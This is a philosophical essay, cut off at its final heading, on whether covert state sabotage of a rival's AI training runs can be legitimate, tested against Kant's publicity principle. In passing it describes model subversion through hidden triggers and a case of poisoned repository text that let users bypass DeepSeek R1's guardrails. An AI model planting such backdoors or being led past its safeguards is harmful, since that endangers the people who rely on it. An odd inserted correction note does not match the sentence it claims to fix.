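# Covert sabotage of foreign AI programs and whether legitimate coercion must be publicly justified

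## What covert sabotage of an AI program is and what is kept secret

Covert sabotage of a foreign AI program is one state's secret disruption of another state's work on artificial intelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states will respond to any rival's bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage, a standoff they named Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The state behind such an operation might hide its role, its reasons or both. Whether the operation can still be legitimate is an older sort of question. Immanuel Kant held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the rule behind it could not survive being made public.

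Suppose a company in State B, backed by its government, starts a large training run, the long computation in which an AI model learns from data. State A's intelligence service thinks the finished model would be dangerous. Its operatives gain access to the project and secretly interfere, so that the run finishes but the model is clearly weaker than B's engineers had forecast. The engineers suspect the data, then a batch of faulty chips, then their own forecast, and finally blame an ordinary technical failure. B has lost some months and a lot of money. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Mahmood, 2026), a brief for the America First Policy Institute, cites an estimate that a single large run in 2024 cost up to $400 million.

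The story is close to one told by Hendrycks and colleagues, in which hackers degrade training until the result is "lackluster". They add that nobody can predict the outcome of a training run very well even when nothing has gone wrong, which gives an attacker cover. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a study of secret tampering with AI systems, counters that a degraded model is relatively easy to spot because developers test their models all the time. Both points can be true, since B's engineers will learn from their tests that the model is weak but not why, and A only needs to hide the cause.

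Something similar has probably already happened to a nuclear program. Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* reports that researchers at the security firm Symantec worked out that Fast16, malicious software from 2005, falsified the results of simulated nuclear detonations. The physicist David Albright thinks a change of 1 to 5 percent would have made a sound test look like a failure without looking odd to the engineers, who were most likely Iranian. Fast16's developers kept adding support for more versions of the simulation software, out of sequence, so the Symantec researchers suspect that the engineers blamed the software and kept switching to older or newer versions.

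### Covert, clandestine, overt, declared

An operation is covert when its sponsor intends its role to be neither apparent nor acknowledged, even if everyone notices the effects. US law defines covert action similarly. An operation is clandestine when the sponsor wants the operation itself to go unnoticed, whether or not it would later admit responsibility. The running example is both. If A's agents had burned down B's data center and A's government had kept quiet, the fire would have been covert but not clandestine, since B would know it had been attacked but not by whom. A spy who copies B's files and hopes that B never notices is acting clandestinely, even if the spy's own service publicly takes credit decades later.

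Covertness depends on what A intends, while deniability lasts only as long as nobody can show that A did it. A covert operation can therefore stop being deniable. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, was covert, but Zero Day now attributes it to the United States and Israel without qualification.

An operation is overt if its sponsor makes no effort to hide its role. It is openly declared if the sponsor also says publicly, before or after, what it is doing and on what grounds. A missile fired from A's territory at B's data center is overt even if A's government never mentions it.

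Hendrycks and colleagues draw the line between covert and overt differently. They describe a ladder of escalation that runs from espionage through covert sabotage, "overt cyberattacks" and physical attacks on data centers to wider hostilities. Their cyberattacks are overt because B can see the disruption. But A could still deny having caused it, and the attack would then be covert in the terms used here. The difference matters for everything that follows because if B can see an attack but doesn't know who carried it out, it has a grievance but nobody to take it to.

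A's sabotage is also preventive, meaning it targets a danger that may arise later rather than an attack that is under way or about to begin. B's model does not exist yet when A acts, so A is relying on a forecast of what the model could do and what B would do with it.

### Sabotage, espionage and copying

The philosopher Fabre (2024), in *Espionage, Ethics, and Law*, defines espionage as seeking information about others, typically foreign actors, that they are trying to keep secret, and treats sabotage as a separate subject. Information security specialists draw a similar distinction based on what the attacker damages. Banerjee and Aarne apply the field's standard scheme to AI. A system has confidentiality if outsiders cannot get its secrets, above all the model's weights, which are the numbers that store what it has learned. It has integrity if nobody has tampered with it, and availability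 if it runs when its owners need it. Espionage breaches confidentiality, while sabotage damages integrity or availability.

Copying a model may not require a break-in. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of somebody else's model. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026) accused six Chinese firms of doing this through millions of exchanges with American models, against the American companies' terms of use and probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. If the accusation is right, the American companies lost part of their lead, but their models still worked as well as before. In the running example, by contrast, B loses the model itself, or most of it, and A gains nothing it could use.

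Banerjee and Aarne also distinguish "model sabotage", which makes a model less capable, from "model subversion", which plants behavior that serves the attacker, such as a hidden trigger that makes a coding model write insecure software. In the example, A only wants to make B's model worse. A subverted model would go on to harm whoever relied on it, including B's hospitals and banks, and A would have to justify that harm separately.

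In practice, these activities are hard to tell apart at the point of entry, because a saboteur has to learn about the target first. If B catches an intruder partway through, often neither B nor anyone who later reads about the break-in can tell whether the intruder came to read, copy or do damage.

### Four things a state can keep secret

People who argue about "secret sabotage" can mean quite different things by the word "secret". A state can hide any of the following:

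1. The time and means of the operation: when it acts, and how.
2. Who did it.
3. The policy that permits it: the standing rule about which projects the state will disrupt, and on whose authority.
4. The legal and moral reasons for it: why the state thinks it may do such a thing at all.

All four are secret in the example above. B does not know that there was an operation, so it has no reason to ask who ran it. A has never said publicly that it would disrupt foreign training runs, and its lawyers' opinion on the subject is classified.

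A can keep some of these things secret and disclose others. It has to hide the time and means, because engineers who know of tampering will look for it and repair it. It has no such direct need to hide its policy or its reasons. A could publish a rule that it will disrupt certain kinds of project, along with the legal argument for the rule, and still keep each operation secret. B's engineers would then presumably be more suspicious of their next bad result. How much A would lose by that matters a good deal, but it is hard to estimate in the abstract.

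A policy can also be partly secret, as when a government announces that it has one but withholds most of its contents. For example, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the US deter theft and sabotage of American AI with a detailed, largely classified internal framework and a short, deliberately vaguer public posture. The strategy relies on responses such as sanctions and diplomatic consequences and is not a plan for sabotage.

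These secrets also don't all come out at the same time. Stuxnet stayed hidden for three years, until it spread beyond the Iranian plant and crashed other machines. How Fast16 works is now public, some two decades later, but who made it is still uncertain. SecurityWeek's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware ‘Fast16’ Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions* reports evidence that the United States may have developed it, while Zero Day narrows the possible developers only to the United States, Israel or another ally. Secrets are also kept from some people and not others. A committee of A's legislators might know everything on the list while A's citizens, B's government and every third state know none of it.

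### Justified and legitimate

An act is justified if there is sufficient reason for it. It is legitimate if the agent also has the standing to impose it on others. Suppose a factory is poisoning a river, and a man who lives downstream bills the owner for a fair fine, which he means to spend on cleaning the water. The owner may deserve exactly that fine, but does not owe it to the man, because the man has no authority to impose it.

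A could be in the same position. Fabre's account of espionage suggests what a full justification might require. She holds that espionage is permissible only as a means to thwart violations of fundamental moral rights, and only where it is necessary, proportionate and effective. Fabre does not extend this to sabotage, but suppose that it does extend, and that A meets every condition. B's model would have been a menace, nothing gentler would have stopped it, and the harm to B was small by comparison. A then had sufficient reason to act, but that leaves open whether A had the authority to act. B did not agree to A's role, no treaty or court assigned it, and A is a competitor that benefits whenever B falls behind.

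The more distant and disputable a danger is, the more it matters whether A was entitled to settle the dispute by itself. A passer-by who sees someone about to shoot seems to need no licence to grab the person's arm. If A's case were like that, any justified action it took would be more or less legitimate too. But A has only an intelligence estimate about a model that nobody has finished training, and well-informed people could read the same estimate and disagree.

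Coercion makes A's standing matter more, and it also calls for reasons. B could weigh advice to stop and ignore it, but coercion works whether or not B is persuaded. A common view in moral and political philosophy is that whoever overrides other people's judgment owes them at least a reason they could hear, examine and dispute, even if they do not accept it. A reason that A could never state to B is suspect, since it may be only that A benefits. A target that hears the reason can also point out a mistake, or change course and so make further coercion unnecessary. B can do neither in the example, because it does not know that it crossed a limit that anyone had set. It will very likely fix what it takes to be the fault and start the run again.

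Covert sabotage is not coercion in the narrow sense of getting people to do something by threatening them. A has broken B's project, but it has threatened nobody and has not pressured B to do anything. The demand for reasons still seems to apply, though a defender of A might argue that it suits only threats and commands. If a state owes reasons to a rival that knows it is under pressure, it can hardly owe fewer to a rival from which it hides the sabotage.

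*Correction: the last sentence above slipped into the first person. It should read: "That defense is weak. If a state owes reasons to a rival that at least knows it is under pressure, it can hardly owe fewer to a rival that it also keeps in the dark."*

Whether A could justify its actions to B's engineers depends largely on its reason for acting. Hendrycks and colleagues give two reasons to fear a rival's AI project. The rival may lose control of its AI, which endangers everybody, or it may keep control and dominate everybody else. B's engineers could share the first fear, since they would be among the victims. Fabre discusses a related argument by Lars Christie about an undercover agent who deceives a terrorist commander's family. Christie argues that the relatives, if they learned the truth, would have reason to welcome the deception because it kept them from becoming a threat to a justified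 mission. A could try a similar argument on B's engineers, but hardly if its real worry was that B would get ahead. B can understand that worry but has little cause to welcome what A did because of it.

### The public record to December 2026

Searches of news and policy writing up to early December 2026 found no credible report that a state has secretly sabotaged another state's AI program. This finding excludes wartime strikes on data centers, and it rests largely on American and other Western sources, where accusations by China, Iran or Russia might not appear. The lack of reports is also weak evidence that no sabotage has happened. In the running example, B blames bad luck, so nobody has anything to report. Sabotage can also take years to uncover. Fast16 dates from 2005, but a mention of it surfaced only in 2017, in a leak of American hacking tools. A researcher found a sample in 2019,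 and he and a colleague needed years, and finally the help of AI, to work out what it did.

Reports of theft are much easier to find than reports of sabotage. Although Mahmood's brief has "sabotage" in its title, its solid cases concern stealing and copying, such as that of Linwei Ding, whom a US jury convicted in January 2026 of taking thousands of pages of AI trade secrets from Google. Mahmood writes that China "may soon" attempt sabotage. He also reports a belief among industry insiders that foreign states regularly steal the weights of leading models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented case of such theft as of December 2025.

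Intrusions come closer to sabotage, because a saboteur needs access. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *aisn 71 cyberattacks and datacenter moratorium bill* describes attacks on the AI industry's software infrastructure that stole private data and left backdoors in developers' computers. Google linked one of the largest to North Korean hackers. On December 5, 2026, The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches* carried a Reuters story on suspected Chinese break-ins at US agencies, along with a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models remain vulnerable to state-backed hackers. Reuters could not verify either account. Neither story includes a claim that anyone damaged a model.

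A covert influence campaign against an AI program has the same purpose as sabotage but a different method. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, describes allegations that China-linked operators have tried to turn American opinion against data centers (FDD, 2026). If the allegations are true, the operators were covertly trying to slow a rival's AI program. But they did it by persuading people under a false identity, and Americans still decide whether to block a data center.

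These accounts document only one case of tampering with a leading model, and no state was behind it. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on it. According to Banerjee and Aarne, users could then bypass the model's safety guardrails. By their definitions this is subversion, because R1 did not become less capable.

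Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, described mutual sabotage as one possible future and called the thinking about it "nascent". Banerjee and Aarne judged state sabotage unlikely at the level of AI they considered, arguing that the United States and China were not in an urgent race to general AI and that weapons development did not yet depend on it. They expected states to begin sabotage once AI became central to weapons.

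## Kant's publicity test and his own case of the rising power

Kant came close to discussing A's situation in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), a short essay in the form of a draft treaty. It has six preliminary articles to make war less likely and less harmful, three definitive articles for a lasting peace, and two appendices on whether politics can be moral. The second appendix contains the publicity test, which Kant illustrates with several cases, including one where states want to attack a neighbor because it has become too strong.

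The first appendix suggests whom Kant had in mind. It describes a politician who tailors his morality to his interests and secretly follows three maxims. (A maxim, for Kant, is the rule someone acts on, including its purpose.) The politician acts first and justifies it later, because people accept excuses more readily after the act. He denies responsibility for what he did, so if he has conquered a neighbor, he blames human nature and says the neighbor would otherwise have attacked first. And he divides his opponents in order to rule them. The second maxim, including its excuse, fits a covert preventive operation rather well. *La publicidad como criterio de justicia* (Beade, 2021) points out that all three maxims would fail if the politician announced them. Kant adds that everyone already knows these tricks, and that great powers are ashamed of them only when they don't work. But knowing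 that states in general do such things is different from hearing a particular state declare that it will.

### Two ways to fail

Kant arrives at the test by setting aside everything particular about public law, such as which states exist and how badly people behave. He thinks this leaves only the requirement that people be able to know the law. He argues that rights come only from justice, and that nothing that had to stay hidden could be just. Anyone who claims to be acting within their rights must therefore be relying on a principle that they could make public. His formula is that actions that affect the rights of others are wrong "if their maxim is incompatible with publicity", as translated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005). He says that the formula, like an axiom, is certain and cannot be proved.

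A maxim can be incompatible with publicity in two ways. First, announcing it would defeat its purpose. A man who borrows money with no intention of repaying it, for example, cannot tell the lender so. Second, announcing it would turn everyone against the plan, and the planner could foresee this without asking anyone, because the maxim threatens everyone with injustice.

Kant joins the two conditions, self-defeat and threatening everyone, with "and", so it is unclear whether a maxim must meet both to fail the test or only one. A house buyer who told the seller the most she would pay would end up paying it, yet few people think that her silence wrongs the seller. If self-defeat were enough, Kant would seem to be committed to saying that it does, but he could avoid this conclusion if the maxim must also threaten everyone. In his examples, however, he usually stops once he has shown self-defeat.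 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same tension, observing that his general statement suggests a maxim that rational people could accept, while his examples are about plans that backfire.

Beade, following the Kant scholar K. R. Davis, takes the "everyone" in universal opposition to be an ideal public of rational people who would refuse to have their rights violated, not a real audience. Novak (2025), in *Kant's principle of publicity, global governance, and international negotiations*, infers that a real public might not condemn an unjust act. A's government therefore could not pass the test by polling its own citizens, many of whom would probably welcome the failure of B's model.

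### What passing the test does not show

The publicity test is only negative. Acting on a maxim that fails it is wrong, but a maxim that passes may still be unjust. Kant says this himself, because anyone with overwhelming power can announce even unjust plans and still carry them out.

The test also applies to maxims, not to each act. A does not fail it merely by hiding the date of an operation, or even the fact that there was one, because only the rule A acted on has to be compatible with publicity. A does not have to publish the rule either. As Novak observes, a government can run this test of publicity in private, which is somewhat paradoxical. She also warns against treating Kant as an early campaigner for transparency, since publicity in his work is mostly a means of testing laws and arguments.

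Officials who apply the publicity test in secret have an interest in the result, and no outsider can tell them that they have imagined the public's reaction too kindly. The legal philosopher David Luban, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks that officials are most likely to make policies that could withstand publicity when there is a good chance that the policies will have to. Zinkin (2016), in *Making the Ideal Real*, goes further and finds in Kant a moral duty not to keep one's maxims secret. She is arguing against Christine Korsgaard, who holds that people may sometimes sidestep the moral law when dealing with evil. Zinkin replies that openness is itself the way to deal with evil in a world that is far from ideal. If she is right, A must do more than adopt a policy on foreign AI projects that it could publish; it should actually publish it.

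### The neighbor that grew too strong

In Kant's case (b), a neighboring power has made so many acquisitions that other states fear it. He asks whether they may assume that, because it can oppress them, it will, and whether this gives the weaker states a right to attack it together before it has harmed them.

Kant answers by imagining that the small states announce their maxim. Suppose three of them declare that they will jointly attack any neighbor that becomes strong enough to crush them. The strong neighbor may have meant them no harm, but it now knows that they mean to attack it for its strength alone. Since it is stronger, it would be foolish to wait for the attack instead of striking first. Kant thinks the alliance will not save the three, because a competent great power can set them against one another. The announcement therefore brings on the defeat they feared faster and more surely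 than silence would have. Kant concludes that their maxim is illegitimate because it works only as long as it stays secret.

Kant never directly answers whether weaker states may infer a neighbor's intentions from its power. Nor does he say that the maxim threatens everyone, although he could have, since any state might one day grow. His whole argument is that announcing the maxim would defeat its purpose, which depends on a guess about what a strong state would do when threatened. This is odd, because the test is supposed to need no experience of the world. The guess is plausible, but a great power might also reassure its neighbors or ignore them.

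Kant also applies the test to strong states. In case (c), a large state wants to absorb a small one that breaks up its territory. This maxim fails too, because if the large state announced it, the other small states would unite against it, or rival powers would fight it for the small state.

### The same steps for an AI program

A's maxim might be, "When a rival's AI program is about to overtake ours, we will secretly damage it first, even if the rival has done us no harm." Like the small states in case (b), A is acting on what a feared power could do.

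Suppose A announces this maxim. B can then protect itself by screening its staff, keeping clean copies of its data and hiding its next project better. It can also rush to finish before A's operatives get in, perhaps skipping slow safety tests. Or it can sabotage A's program, which A's own principle permits whenever A is ahead. A wants none of these responses. If B rushes, it may gain the lead A feared even sooner. Rushing also makes B more likely to lose control of its AI, which Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a state might fear too. So far the argument follows Kant's, and announcing the maxim defeats its purpose.

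But the result is less certain than in Kant's case, because his formidable neighbor is already stronger and could win a war now, while B is only rising. If A is at least as strong as B, B might decide after A's announcement that the race is not worth running. A would then have got what it wanted by speaking up, as advocates of announced deterrence hope. A warning makes it harder for A to ruin a particular training run, but it may be indispensable if A wants B to hold back in the first place. In that case, the maxim as a whole might survive the announcement, even though each operation would still have to be secret.

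Universal opposition is a better guide because it doesn't depend on who would win. A rule that lets states sabotage the leading AI program threatens every state with an AI program, including A once it takes the lead. A could still accept the rule if it wanted no state to dominate. Hendrycks and colleagues expect something like this, with American projects as exposed to sabotage as any other country's. But if A wants to lead, it would have to announce that it won't tolerate another state's lead and expects every other state to tolerate its own, which none of them has a reason to do.

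Davis would probably say that this is an application of Kant's categorical imperative, the principle that one should act only on maxims one could will as a universal law. According to Beade, Davis treats the publicity test as a version of that principle for politics. Beade disagrees, because the categorical imperative concerns what the agent could will, while the publicity test concerns what everyone else would foreseeably reject. The distinction makes little difference for A, because a state that insists on its own lead can't will that its rivals act on the same rule, and its rivals would reject the rule if they heard it.

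### Probability as a reason to destroy

Kant returns to the fear of rising powers a page or so after case (b), when he accuses "false politics" of outdoing the Jesuits in casuistry. One of its tricks is to word treaties so that politicians can get out of them later. Another is what he calls probabilism, after the Catholic doctrine that a person may act on a respectable opinion even when the opposite opinion is more likely. He says politicians do this when they attribute hostile intentions to others, or when they treat the mere probability that another state will become superior as a legal ground for destroying it, although it is peaceful.

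A's case against B relies on several such probabilities. A's analysts think the training run will probably succeed, the finished model will probably give B a decisive advantage, and B will probably misuse it. Even if each step has an 80 percent probability given the ones before it, the chance that all three hold is only about 51 percent. A defender of A will answer that 51 percent is terrifying when the harm could be the loss of the country or worse, and that sensible people act on much smaller risks. That seems right about prudence, but Kant is talking about legal grounds. A homeowner with excellent reasons to fear what a neighbor is likely to do may buy a lock or call the police, but the fear does not give the homeowner a right to burn down the neighbor's house. A would likewise have to explain what, beyond its fear, gives it a right to sabotage B's program.

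Kant names one more trick, treating it as a trifle when a large state swallows a small one for the supposed greater good of the world. An official who says that B's loss hardly counts next to the safety of humanity is reasoning in a similar way, though sabotaging a training run is nothing like swallowing a state. The official might be right, but people should be suspicious because the one deciding how much B's loss counts is also B's competitor.

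### When the stronger side has nothing to hide

Kant admits that a dominant power can be open about anything. This creates trouble for his test, as his example from domestic politics shows. A people founding a state cannot announce that it will rebel if the ruler becomes a tyrant, because it would then be claiming power over the ruler and he would not really be the ruler. But the ruler can announce that he will execute the leaders of every rebellion, since nobody is strong enough to stop him. Kant concludes that rebellion is wrong, though he grants that a deposed tyrant suffers no injustice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that on this argument a despot's maxims become more likely to pass the test as he gets stronger. It says much the same about case (c), since a large state could safely announce its plans for a small neighbor if it knew that nobody would come to the neighbor's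 aid.

Whether A passes the test could therefore depend on its position in the AI race, even though B suffers the same damage either way. If A is years ahead, and B can neither hide its projects nor retaliate, A can publish its maxim and continue the sabotage. If A is behind, it needs secrecy and so fails the test.

Kant can answer the first half of this objection. Passing the test proves nothing, so the test does not approve of what a dominant A does, and condemning it would take some other argument. But this does not help the weaker side, which fails outright for doing what the stronger side can do openly. People who hide refugees from a murderous government can't announce it either, because the government is powerful enough to stop them, and it would be perverse to infer that they are doing something wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point about the rebellion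 example, where the frustration "merely derives from power relations". Police officers can't announce their raids either, and Luban has proposed repairing the test by counting self-defeat against a maxim only if whatever frustrates it has at least partly a moral justification.

A bigger change is to make the test depend mainly on universal opposition. A maxim would then fail if rational people would have reason to reject it, whether or not they could act against it. Those who hide refugees would pass. A would fail if it were dominant and its purpose was to stay so, because B's citizens have as much reason to reject that purpose when they are helpless as when they are strong. Beade's reading suggests this version, because she treats the opposition as hypothetical and the public as ideal.

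This version gives better answers, but it fits badly with Kant's remark that the supremely powerful need not conceal their maxims, which makes sense only if he was thinking of opposition that could actually stop them. It is also harder to apply. Kant presented the test as a way to settle disputes about right without endless argument, but the revised version requires one to know already what rational people would be entitled to reject, and A and B would disagree about that. Self-defeat is therefore best treated as a warning sign. When officials find that a policy would collapse if they announced it, they should ask why, and the fact that the other side would stop them does not settle whether the policy is wrong.

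### Kant without a federation

Two years after *Perpetual Peace*, Kant seems to have said the opposite about rising powers. In *The Science of Right*, the first part of his *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he discusses when states may go to war and writes that there is a right of prevention if another state is arming. He adds that a state can be a menace merely because it has gained territory and become formidable, before it has done anything, and that in the state of nature an attack on it "would be warrantable". He bases the balance of power on this argument.

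Readers who know only the earlier essay, *Perpetual Peace*, miss this side of Kant. Orend (1999), in *Kant's Just War Theory*, complains that many scholars read that essay alone, or give it far too much weight, and conclude that Kant rejected just war altogether or was even an extreme pacifist. Shell (2005), in *Kant on Just War and ‘Unjust Enemies’*, likewise finds him less averse to force, including pre-emptive war, than people often suppose. She quotes his remark about people in the state of nature that "it is not necessary to wait for actual hostility". According to Classics of Strategy's *Kant and the Birth of Modern Idealism*, he regarded any growth in a state's relative power, whether military, financial or diplomatic, as an incitement to its neighbors. In *Perpetual Peace* itself, Kant remarks that money could provoke a preventive attack if it were not so hard to find out how much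 of it a state has. Rival AI programs are also hard to measure, but today that uncertainty may well make governments more nervous.

The two texts are easier to reconcile than they look. Before he sets out his international cases in *Perpetual Peace*, Kant says that international law is possible only if states already live under some lawful arrangement, by which he means a free federation whose sole purpose is to keep the peace. Case (b) assumes such an arrangement, while the permission in *The Science of Right* is for states that have none and must each judge their own cause.

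This gives A's defenders a good argument, because Kant's federation does not exist. The United Nations cannot force a great power to submit a dispute to anyone, and no body has authority over foreign training runs. If A and B are still in the state of nature with respect to AI, A can cite what Kant wrote in 1797 and say that case (b) doesn't apply yet.

But *The Science of Right* supports prevention much better than it supports secrecy. Kant says that states exercise their right to go to war in order to bring about something closer to a legal condition. An open threat might push B toward an agreement, but hidden sabotage can't, because B doesn't know that anyone wants one. In the same section, he compares unannounced hostilities to retaliation by a state that never sought redress peacefully. He argues that if there is to be any right in war at all, one side must declare it and the other must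 accept the declaration, so that they have something like a contract to seek their rights in this way. A made no declaration. Perhaps damaging a computer model is too minor to count as war. The requirement to declare would then not apply, but presumably neither would the right of war that A was relying on.

The permission also falls well short of the standing to impose something on another state. In the passage that Shell quotes, Kant says that people who mean to stay in a lawless condition do each other no injustice when they fight, because whatever holds for one holds for the other, but that they do wrong in the highest degree by wanting to stay there. On those terms, B could not complain about A's sabotage, and A could not complain if B's hackers attacked A's models. In *Perpetual Peace*, Kant also denies that one state can wage war to punish another, because no state has authority over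 any other.

### Maxims that need publicity

At the end of the second appendix, Kant adds an affirmative principle, that maxims which *need* publicity to achieve their purpose agree with both right and politics. He argues that a policy that can succeed only if everybody knows about it must suit what everybody wants, which he takes to be happiness, and must also respect people's rights, since otherwise they would not trust it. He promised to explain this further on another occasion but, as Novak reports, never did.

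Scholars have struggled with Kant's affirmative principle. According to Novak, Allen Wood takes it to be about policies that the public must know about because they need public support. Domingo García-Marzá doubts that it fits with the negative test, because a thought experiment is not enough when a policy depends on real people's approval. Novak finds it less clear how to apply the affirmative principle than the negative one.

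Some AI policies seem to need publicity in Kant's sense. Suppose A and B agreed to cap the size of training runs and let inspectors into each other's data centers. Neither would keep to the cap for long unless it could see that the other was doing the same, so a secret cap would be nearly useless. A maxim of covert sabotage is at the opposite extreme, because it depends on secrecy. That does not make it wrong, since the affirmative principle describes only one way of being right, and many innocent maxims don't need publicity.

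But needing publicity probably does not make a maxim right. A gang that collects protection money needs every shopkeeper to know what happened to the one who refused. Its maxim depends on publicity and is still extortion. Kant could reply that he meant policies that work by removing distrust, whereas the shopkeepers obey out of fear. The reply is reasonable, but it implies that people's trust makes the maxim right, and publicity is only the usual way to earn that trust. A declared threat to sabotage foreign AI projects would need publicity too, and whether it resembles the inspections or the gang depends on what the threat is for.

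### Keeping later trust possible

Kant's sixth preliminary article, which is meant to apply before any federation of states exists, forbids a state at war to use methods that would make mutual trust impossible once peace returns. His examples are using assassins and poisoners, breaking surrender terms, and inciting treason in the enemy state. He argues that even enemies must have some confidence in each other's character, or they could never make peace and the war would become one of extermination. He also worries that a state that uses such methods in war, spying for instance, will go on using them in peacetime. This article is one of three, out of six, that are strict and take effect at once. States may delay carrying out the others, such as the one on abolishing standing armies.

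Covert sabotage of an AI model has a good deal in common with the acts on Kant's list. The list doesn't include sabotage of a foreign project, and Kant surely didn't have in mind blowing up an enemy's bridge in wartime. But the sabotage of a model works because the victim trusts something, such as a supplier, a data set or a colleague. If A recruits one of B's engineers to do it, that is very close to inciting treason. And A and B are at peace, so A can't justify the sabotage as a necessity of war.

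Shell notes that Kant's limits on conduct in war depend on whether the enemies could later trust each other, not directly on proportionality. A missile fired openly at an empty data center may do B far more damage than a covertly spoiled training run, and by most accounts of proportionality it is worse. On Kant's account, the covert operation could be worse, because afterwards B will not know which of its people and machines it can rely on, or whether it can trust A's word.

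Kant was probably too pessimistic about how much trust states need. The United States and the Soviet Union spied on each other for decades and still signed arms control treaties. Iran concluded a nuclear agreement with the United States and other powers in 2015, five years after the discovery of Stuxnet. Those agreements relied heavily on satellites and inspectors, who could count missiles and centrifuges without trusting anybody. The outcome of a training run is much harder to check because it is so unpredictable. If B found out about one operation, it would have reason to suspect A whenever one of its models performed worse than expected, even when A had done nothing.

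## How specific the rule under test must be

An officer who plans to raid a gang's warehouse on Tuesday night is following several rules. One is to raid this warehouse on Tuesday. Another is to search places without warning when there is strong evidence of serious crime. The officer can't announce the narrower rule, because the gang would clear out by Monday. But governments publish rules like the broader one, and their police still catch people. Kant's test therefore gives opposite results for the same raid, depending on how the officer describes it. Kant never explained how detailed the rule should be.

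The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a similar raid, on a local mafia, to show how much the test's result depends on the wording of the maxim. If a maxim had to include dates and places, the test would forbid nearly every act that relies on surprise, which Kant plainly did not intend. If a maxim can be as general as one likes, nearly everything passes. Suppose the real purpose of a country's courts is to keep the peace, and people accept verdicts more readily if they believe the purpose is justice. Officials could not announce that they encourage this belief for its usefulness. But they could announce that officials may let people mistake one legitimate goal for another whenever this serves the real goal better, and the courts would go on deceiving people as before.

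Requests for government records raise a problem closer to sabotage. A journalist might ask A's government for any files on interference with B's training run. Admitted files would reveal the operation, so the government replies that it can neither confirm nor deny that they exist. US lawyers call this a Glomar response, after a ship the CIA used to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. The government can't explain its reason in the particular case, but it can announce that it will always reply this way when a yes or a no would give away something it may lawfully withhold. It has to make this a general practice, because if it replied this way only when it had something to hide, each such reply would reveal that it did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that such a rule can pass Kant's test as long as the public has debated the permitted grounds for withholding and there are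 procedural checks.

### Four rules for one operation

A's sabotage of B's training run could fall under any of these rules, from the most specific to the most general:

- M1: Disable this run, this week, by this route.
- M2: Secretly disable any foreign project that might overtake us.
- M3: Secretly disable projects past a published danger threshold, after independent approval, and disclose each operation within a fixed time.
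- M4: Do in secret whatever security requires.

M1 fails because B would close the route within hours of the announcement. But this has nothing to do with whether A is in the right. Even if B had signed a treaty allowing surprise shutdowns of dangerous runs, and an international court had approved this one, A still could not announce the week and the route. M1 also leaves out A's purpose, so it is more like an operational order than a maxim in Kant's sense.

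M4 has the opposite problem. A could announce it and lose nothing, because its rivals presumably assume as much already. M4 could cover spying on their engineers, ruining their models or poisoning their scientists, so the announcement would not tell them whether A does any of these. Pozen (2010) runs into the same difficulty in *Deep Secrecy* when he tries to measure how hidden a government secret is, and he calls it the problem of specification. If everyone knows that the president is trying to defeat terrorists, in a sense no method the president uses comes as a complete surprise. Pozen has no general solution, but he suggests looking at what outsiders had notice of and could have expected.

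M4 might still fail because people would oppose it. Luban thinks a government could not announce a policy of keeping all police activities secret, because the public would object to such unchecked power. A's citizens might object to M4 on the same grounds. But A could carry out the same operation under a narrower rule, just as police can use undercover officers without keeping everything secret. So whether M4 passes or fails, the result would not settle whether A may sabotage B's training run.

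M4 is barely a rule, because nearly everything depends on the word "requires". In *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Blog of the APA, 2026), the philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska argues that no one can write down in advance what necessity permits. Suppose a government sets a threshold of danger above which it may override its usual principles. When an unforeseen threat arises, officials can argue that the threshold should be lower, and they can argue this again the next time. Her example is the British government's veto on releasing Cabinet minutes about the Iraq war. The government called the case exceptional, and the Information Commissioner remarked that, at this rate, such minutes would by definition always be exceptional. Mokrosinska allows that a community may look back on an act that no principle could have justified and find no reason to regret it. Following David Owen, she calls this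 vindication, and she stresses that the act remains unjustified. Officials acting on M4 could hope for vindication but could not count on it when they acted.

M2 is a better rule to test because it includes what A wants and when A will act. Announcing M2 might or might not defeat A's purpose, as the discussion of Kant's rising neighbor showed, but B could still learn from it that A targets projects because of their rank. B could adopt every known safety measure and remain a target, while a reckless laboratory in a distant third place would not be one. Other states could see from this that A is mainly protecting its lead.

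Under M3, a project is exposed to sabotage because of the danger it poses. B can protect itself by staying below the threshold, and if it does, A gets what it wanted without an operation. If B crosses the threshold anyway, it will guard its project more carefully because of the warning, and some of A's operations will fail. But gangs also know that the police use undercover officers, and the police still place some. Announcing M3 would therefore make A's operations harder without necessarily defeating the rule's purpose.

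If A publishes the threshold, B can design a project that stays just below it and is nearly as dangerous. A would then be tempted to keep part of the threshold secret. Keeping a small part secret may be harmless, but if A withholds most of the criteria, B can no longer tell what is safe, and M3 becomes something like M4.

It also matters whether M3 applies to A. If A reads "projects" as "foreign projects", it could build a model past the threshold while sabotaging everyone else who tried, and the rule would protect A's lead almost as well as M2 does. Rivals would have reason to accept M3 only if A stopped its own projects at the same threshold, or at least agreed that others could enforce the threshold against it. They would also want to know who approves an operation and how long A may wait before disclosing it.

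### Finding the rule A acted on

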